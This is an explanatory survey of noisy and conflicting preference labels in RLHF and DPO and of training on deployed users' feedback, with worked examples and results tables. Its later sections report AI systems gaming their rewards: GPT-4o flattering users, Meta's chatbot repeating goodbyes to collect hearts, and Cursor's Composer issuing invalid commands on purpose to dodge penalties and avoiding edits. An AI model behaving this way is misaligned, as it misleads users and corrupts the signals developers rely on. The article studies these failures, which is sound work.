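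| Assumed flip rate | Share who really prefer A | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 81.25% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| 25% | 100% | infinite |

The split itself fits every row. Sampling error also matters, because with only 100 raters the uncorrected gap could plausibly be between 0.65 and 1.55.

Finally, if nobody made a mistake, the 25 dissenters wanted detail and would choose B every time. The gap of 1.10 then describes the mix of people who gave the labels, and 1.47 is no better, because it treats some sincere choices as mistakes. If A is also worth 1 more than B to each of the 75, and B is worth 5 more than A to each of the 25, then B is better on average by (25 × 5 − 75 × 1)/100 = 0.5, although both gaps favour A.

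DPO can turn a moderate split in preferences into a model that almost always gives one answer. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and τ is 0.1, fitting a gap of ln 3 perfectly makes A 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as B. Correcting for flips raises this ratio to about 2.3 million. In both cases, the 25 would practically never get the detailed answer.

### How often raters disagree, and why

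For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had released only combined labels. Most of the prompts came from real users. MultiPref raters compared two answers and could call a tie. HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the difference between the scores as the preference.

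| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Agreement (weighted kappa; 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs on which raters preferred different answers | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs on which each answer had a rater who strongly preferred it | 11% | 15% |

The 39 and 24 per cent figures exclude pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. The original HelpSteer2 release also excludes pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it uses data that shows more agreement among raters than the developers found.

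To find the causes, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
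| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A rate of 20 per cent in a sample of this size is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a reader looking for the cause of a disagreement will often identify length, even if the rater chose carelessly.

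Other evidence also suggests that disagreement isn't random. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that disagreement is partly predictable in its datasets, one of which covers chatbot preferences. This rules out label flips that are equally likely for every pair, but not the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more disagreement when two answers are close in value.

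Some raters' choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, whereas purely random answers would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But if the inconsistent raters also held different views from the rest, losing those views could explain part of the change.

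Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that people without expertise could not easily judge some mathematics and coding pairs. When people relabelled a set of verified pairs without AI tools, they matched the verified labels 76 to 81 per cent of the time. A language model that drew on human labels and retrieved similar examples matched them 84 to 93 per cent of the time. These figures measure agreement with one team's verified labels, so they favour methods similar to the one the team used to produce those labels.

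Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer, 6.1 per cent in UltraFeedback (labelled by a language model), and 39 per cent in Anthropic's HH and 48 per cent in SHP (both labelled by humans). If all the noise in SHP came from random flips, its labels would be barely more accurate than coin tosses.

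### Tracing the labels that do harm

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, found much less noise in the helpfulness half of HH. People re-examined 100 random pairs and judged 13 labels wrong, 69 right and 18 pairs tied. The gap between 13 and 39 per cent evidently depends on which part of the dataset an auditor examines and what standard the auditor applies.

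The main purpose of the study was to find bad labels automatically. An influence function estimates how a reward model's loss on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the trusted-set loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted examples. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

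The first test of the method used 15,000 pairs in which some labels had been flipped to favour longer answers (6.56 per cent) or flattering ones (4.17 per cent). A flipped label had a higher influence than an untouched one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery, compared with about 60 per cent for other scoring methods. The trusted set has to resemble the training data. When it came from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure fell to 62 per cent.

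The researchers collected the 100 pairs whose original labels had the most harmful influence, using a trusted set in which the better answer was also short. People judged 47 of the labels wrong and 38 right, and called 15 pairs ties. The method clearly finds suspicious labels, but flipping all 100 would have spoiled almost as many as it corrected. The paper credits two people with the survey labels, so these judgments reflect very few opinions.

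A second experiment simulated two raters with different priorities, using HelpSteer2's human scores for each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The simulated expert, Alice, weighted these scores by 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she rated an answer 0.66 lower if it was two points wordier and otherwise equal. The researchers tried five versions of the simulated novice, Bob, each with different weights from Alice's. With a positive weight on verbosity, Bob would always choose the wordier of two otherwise equal answers, and his choice would not be a mistake.

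Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice 432. The program identified which of Bob's labels most helped or hurt the prediction of Alice's choices, and used them to adjust his weights. His agreement with her rose by 15.8 per cent, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 per cent. The method treated Bob as mistaken because the researchers had declared Alice the expert. Her weights were those the HelpSteer2 developers had found to work best on a benchmark. If Bob had been a user who liked longer answers, the same procedure would have removed that preference.

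### Correcting for random flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance ε of a random flip, and that the learner knows ε. If L is the DPO loss for a label and L′ is the loss for the reversed label, their corrected loss is

((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

A true label is recorded correctly with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging the loss over both cases cancels the L′ terms and leaves L with the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels.

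For the 75–25 split with ε = 0.1, this loss gives the gap of 1.47. Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds ε · L′ instead of subtracting it and gives a gap of 0.85, which is further from 1.47 than the uncorrected 1.10.

The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the flip rate. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. It would be about 500 at the rate estimated for SHP.

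In one test, a small language model completed film reviews, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each review was. The researchers dropped pairs with similar rewards and then flipped 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88 and label smoothing reached 0.83. The corrected loss reached 0.99, as good as DPO with clean labels. This was an ideal case, because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate.

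Nobody knows the noise rate in the HH dataset, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. They measured how much each method improved the chatbot's win rate against the answers that raters had chosen. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51 per cent for the corrected loss, 46 per cent for DPO and 39 per cent for label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree, so this test cannot measure how well the chatbot serves people with minority preferences.

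With ε set to 0, the corrected loss is ordinary DPO, so it does no harm if the designer knows that the labels are clean. Assuming noise that isn't there is riskier. Under DPO, the update for a pair shrinks as the chatbot learns to fit its label. The corrected loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every update, so training keeps pushing the chatbot toward the label even after it has learned to fit it. If all 100 raters sincerely preferred A and the designer assumed that 10 per cent of labels were flipped, the corrected share preferring A would be 112.5 per cent, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between A and B grew without limit.

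Several methods address flipped labels in other ways. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reweights the pairs using an extra parameter, which may need tuning for each dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that its methods still perform well in tests where flips are more likely between answers with similar scores. *PLC-DPO* (2026) aims to correct both noisy and ambiguous labels, and its experiments randomly swap up to 30 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback. Those experiments start from the dataset's own labels, so "0 per cent noise" means only that the researchers added no noise.

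### Leaving the error curve open

A designer can also avoid choosing a formula for the errors. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that a rater's chance of picking response A over response B rises with the gap between their rewards, along an unknown curve that is the same for every pair. This assumption is strictly weaker than Bradley-Terry. As long as the gaps are bounded, it also covers random flips at an unknown rate, which flatten the usual curve towards 50 per cent. In one version of the method, the program sorts the pairs by their current estimated gap, fits the best rising curve to the raters' choices, trains the policy with that curve for a while, and repeats.

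Kallus tested this with simulated raters. In effect, half of them leaned towards one answer by an amount s, and half leaned towards the other by the same amount. With s = 1.5, a true gap of 1 gives a split of about 56–44, and a true gap of 2 gives about 94–6. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these splits into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap seems more than eleven times as large as the first, when it is twice as large.

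When s was 0 and the usual curve was correct, all the methods performed well. As s grew, DPO got worse, while the best of the new methods stayed ahead throughout. Another version, which fits a rising curve, was robust but less accurate. A small test with a language model and 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, although the methods that estimate the curve were less stable there. In these tests, the weaker assumption therefore reduced performance only slightly on clean labels, but it made training harder. A reward model supplied the labels for the language-model test, so that test does not show which curve fits real raters.

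Sun and colleagues make almost the same assumption about raters but require the reward model only to rank answers correctly. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. The classifier processes one answer at a time, so an answer that lost to an excellent rival gets the same label as one that lost to a poor rival.

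They compared the two kinds of reward model in more than 12,000 runs with simulated raters, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers performed better as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38 per cent. Below about 10 per cent, the Bradley-Terry models were better, so here the classifiers' weaker requirement reduced accuracy on clean data. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula at every noise level, so the Bradley-Terry models' assumption was true even where the classifiers did better. This suggests that the classifiers worked better with limited, noisy data, not that they corrected a wrong assumption about the raters.

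Ranking answers correctly is enough for some uses of a reward model but not for others. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gives the same result with either. But if training also keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, with τ = 1 and the three answers equally likely at the start, the chatbot gives the best answer 67 per cent of the time under the first model and more than 99.9 per cent under the second. Kallus shows that an even weaker assumption, that the better answer in each pair wins more than half the time, is generally not enough to determine the sizes of the reward differences.

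### Ties

A rater who sees no difference but has to choose may guess. The 75–25 split could have come from 60 people who preferred A, 10 who preferred B and 30 who guessed. A tie button would let the designer identify those 30, but the designer would still have to decide what a tie means. Counting each tie as half a vote for either answer gives the old gap of 1.10, while dropping the ties gives ln 6, or 1.79. A fuller model would also need an assumption about how small a gap has to be before a rater calls a tie.

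Zhang and colleagues examined how Bradley-Terry reward models trained on MultiPref treat pairs that most raters called ties. Ideally, the model would give each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 66 per cent chance when trained on majority votes and 58 per cent when trained on every rater's label. Using every label also lowered this average from 79 to 67 per cent on pairs where raters agreed. These results show that the usual loss handles ties badly, but they don't cover models with ties built in.

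### Raters who want different things

All of these remedies keep a single scale of quality, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) drop in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or instructions. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention a grant for low-income students because most of its customers are better off and would rather read about something else.

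If raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. This ranking can conflict with the majority's preference. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C among the options, it would rank A first. The majority could also prevent this result by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent.

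If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value to raters. Otherwise, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to give each answer a distribution of values. In the simpler version, the distribution has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the loss when a rater prefers A to B is

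L = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

They tested this on the HH dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They mixed the two halves without marking which half each comparison came from. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often its scores matched raters' choices about helpfulness. The cautious versions judge each answer by the lowest 1 per cent of its predicted score distribution.

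| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, mixed labels | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories of value, mixed labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

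The mean-and-spread model allowed for hidden context and was as helpful as the ordinary one, while the version with categories scored two points lower. Neither was safer on its own. The reduction in harmful answers came from the cautious rule, which reflects a judgement that the designer should avoid answers some raters may strongly dislike. The models' results also revealed that the labels were mixed. With the mean-and-spread model, the answer itself explained 0.53 of the variation in value on mixed labels, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves.

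For the vaccine question, a cautious rule would favour the detailed answer if the true values were known, because its worst outcome would be a loss of 1 for some users, compared with a loss of 5 for others from the other answer. But 100 choices between two answers don't reveal those values. Estimating them would require comparisons with other answers, and even those might not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution, using every rater's label instead of the majority vote. These models scored 0.16 higher at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model predicts disagreement, a developer could have the chatbot ask whether the user wants a short or detailed answer. However, Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks that use a language model as judge unduly penalise chatbots for asking.

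## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

People who use a chatbot at work or at home react to its answers while trying to get something else done. Developers can collect far more of these reactions than paid raters' comparisons, but usually nobody has asked the users what they meant. Each label rests on a guess:

| What the user does | Usual label | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up | The answer was good | It flattered her |
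| Rephrases her question | The answer was bad | It showed her what she needed to ask |
| Accepts a code suggestion | She wanted it | Accepting it and fixing it was quicker than typing |
| Leaves without comment | She was satisfied | She gave up, or believed a wrong answer |

### One message, three labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get from the station to the museum. It describes a 25-minute walk, and she replies, "What about by bus?" She may have wanted a bus from the start, in which case the walking directions deserve a negative label. She may be comparing walking with taking the bus, in which case the directions were useful and deserve a positive label. Or it may have started to rain, in which case her message is a new request that has no bearing on the first answer, and the directions deserve no label.

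If the developer chooses the negative label, training can either make the walking directions less likely or teach the chatbot to answer the original question with a bus route. The second option assumes that other people who ask the same question also want a bus, although they don't mention one.

### How much users say

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in exchange for free access. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat's longer conversations. Excluding opening messages, about 55 per cent were new requests, 36 per cent asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, 7 per cent repeated the request unchanged, and fewer than 2 per cent were praise. The "new request" category included substantial reformulations, so a rephrased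 question could be counted either as a new request or as another attempt at the old one.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sampled 100,000 English WildChat conversations, 63 per cent of which had only one user message. A language model judged that 62,557 of the conversations had failed in some way. In 79 per cent of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12 per cent the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. If none of the successful conversations contained a complaint, a rule that labelled every conversation without a complaint as a success would have been wrong 57 per cent of the time.

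That estimate depends on the language model's judgement. The most common failure was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. Counting a walkaway as a failure assumes that the user's silence means she didn't get what she needed, but she may have left because she had her answer. In conversations with more than one user message, the share of invisible failures fell to 50 per cent.

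Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The newer models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible. But hardly any of these failures could have been visible, because no user replied to the new answers.

### Training on complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked every user message after the first as feedback or not. Some came from WildChat and some from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling error. These are the messages that contained feedback:

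| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback was negative. Feedback is probably less common in ordinary use than these rates suggest, because an earlier study had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat conversations were unusually long, with about six user messages each.

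Liu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find feedback in larger samples. When tested on the hand-marked conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Many of the messages treated as complaints in the later experiments may therefore not have been complaints. The error rates are uncertain, because the share of feedback in the test messages implied by the paper's tables ranges from about 25 to 83 per cent.

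Feedback was also related to what the user had asked for. The researchers took 1,000 random prompts, 1,000 followed by complaints and 1,000 followed by praise, and scored them on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, random prompts averaged 0.31, those followed by complaints 0.23 and those followed by praise 0.18. Much of the praise came from users who were trying to get round the chatbot's safety rules and encouraging it to go on. In WildChat, the three averages were almost equal, and prompts followed by praise scored slightly higher only because of their high creativity scores.

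To test whether complaints could improve a chatbot, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old prompts. In one version it saw only the prompt, and in the other it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. GPT-4 then scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The scores after training on WildChat were:

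| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using users' complaints improved results on the short questions and worsened them on the long ones. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that the complaints did not improve Mistral's MT-Bench score. Most of Mistral's large improvement over its starting point came from copying a stronger model, which required no feedback. A simpler method, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets.

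Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a chatbot that has learned to offer a bus route to people who didn't mention buses could well become worse at following clear requests.

### Whether judges miss the improvement

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that feedback works and that the evaluation is at fault. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in coding and mathematics. A language model then inserted four kinds of errors, such as swapping cause and effect, and wrote corrections like those a user might send. A second dataset contained 1,000 real complaints from chatbot conversations.

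Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In a separate test, the same stronger model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not:

| Feedback | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
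|---|---|---|---|---|
| On inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| On inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

An honest thumbs-down carries about as much information as a message stating only that the answer was wrong. Even such a message raised the larger model's success on inserted errors from 86 to 90 per cent and the smaller one's from 49 to 60 per cent.

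The results for inserted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. People confirmed that 92 per cent of a sample of the inserted errors spoiled the answer, and their verdicts on the fixes agreed closely with the model's (a kappa of 0.81). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. A revision of this kind counted as "fixed" if it did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revisions had been written with the complaint in view. The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other one. The researchers found it prohibitively difficult to compare the pairs by hand, so there are no human verdicts on which revision was better.

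The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, automated judges often preferred answers written without the feedback. Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint in only 9 per cent of WildChat comparisons. Adding the complaint to the model's input raised this to 44 per cent, still less than half. The lack of information about what the user wanted therefore explains much of the preference.

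Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model, and they first removed complaints that reflected one user's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. This filter removed about half the complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without it. A complaint can help fix an answer for the user who made it and still be a bad label for training a model that will answer other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but they didn't test this.

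There is some evidence that feedback from users might improve a model's reasoning. Jin and colleagues trained a model on answers rewritten in response to complaints, and its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. However, the complaints came from simulated users and only concerned solutions that human annotators had already marked as wrong. For real conversations, the researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and found that filtering for quality was essential.

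### Letting the model interpret the reply

A developer can also avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its earlier answer:

A = log(probability of the word given the conversation and the next message / probability of the word given the conversation alone)

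Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose the chatbot gave "walk" a probability of 0.6 in its directions to the museum, but gives it only 0.2 with the user's later question about the bus in its context. Then A is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes the word less likely. If the user had asked what 27 × 4 is instead, the probabilities would hardly change, so training would hardly change the model.

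This handles unrelated messages well, but the assumption about intent remains. The model is prompted to use the future message as a guide to its answer, so the question about the bus would probably count against the walking directions even if the user only asked because of the rain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Its scores rose on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, three scores rose and two fell, and none changed by more than 1.4 points. They warn that the method cannot tell well-meaning users from those trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

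### Thumbs and hearts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In training it, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

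OpenAI could not say how much of the problem came from the clicks, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, also without separating the effects of the changes. Neither account reports retraining the model without the clicks to measure their effect.

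OpenAI's user tests before the launch could not have exposed a misreading of the clicks, because they relied on similar signals. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. If people reward flattery, it would look like an improvement in such a test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because users seemed to like it.

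Meta ran a cleaner experiment, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and counted every message without a heart as a negative example, so here silence meant disapproval. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

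| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase in hearts means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

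The reward model also penalised valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. *WildReward* (2026) describes the same problem in WildChat, where users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request.

Meta changed only one weight and assigned users at random, so its experiment shows that training on hearts caused these effects. OpenAI's account cannot show the same for thumbs, but it does show the value of monitoring real use, because the company recognised a problem that its own tests had missed within two days of the full release. Both companies' feedback comes from huge numbers of people with real problems to solve. However, neither company reports why people clicked, and the data do not distinguish a heart for a warm goodbye from a heart for a correct answer.

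### Accepted suggestions

Code editors get a more definite signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains on these decisions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

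0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Not accepting a suggestion is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer takes eleven seconds to read a long suggestion, even if she then uses it.

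Acceptance doesn't prove that a suggestion was useful either. GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company began to also count how many accepted characters programmers kept. An early attempt at reinforcement learning produced overly long completions padded with comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

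Finished work was also a poor label. For a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub first trained on pull requests, which are sets of completed changes submitted for review. The resulting model tended to leave unfinished code alone and often suggested nothing. Pull requests leave out abandoned edits and the order in which people made changes, and they contain almost no cases where the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub replaced them with recordings of volunteers at work. Even then, some users found that suggestions appeared too readily, while others wanted them sooner. In its November 2025 release, GitHub reduced the rate at which suggestions appeared by 24.5 per cent, which suits the first group better than the second. The acceptance rate rose by 26.5 per cent.

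Since April 2026, GitHub has also trained models on the suggestions that individual users accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. It reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates, but acceptance is much the same signal that GitHub trains on.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways the training went wrong. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead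 of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can game a benchmark more easily than it can fool real users, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Their trials of an earlier version, Composer 1.5, give some support. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the agent also became 10.3 per cent faster, and some of those users may have been happier because they waited less.
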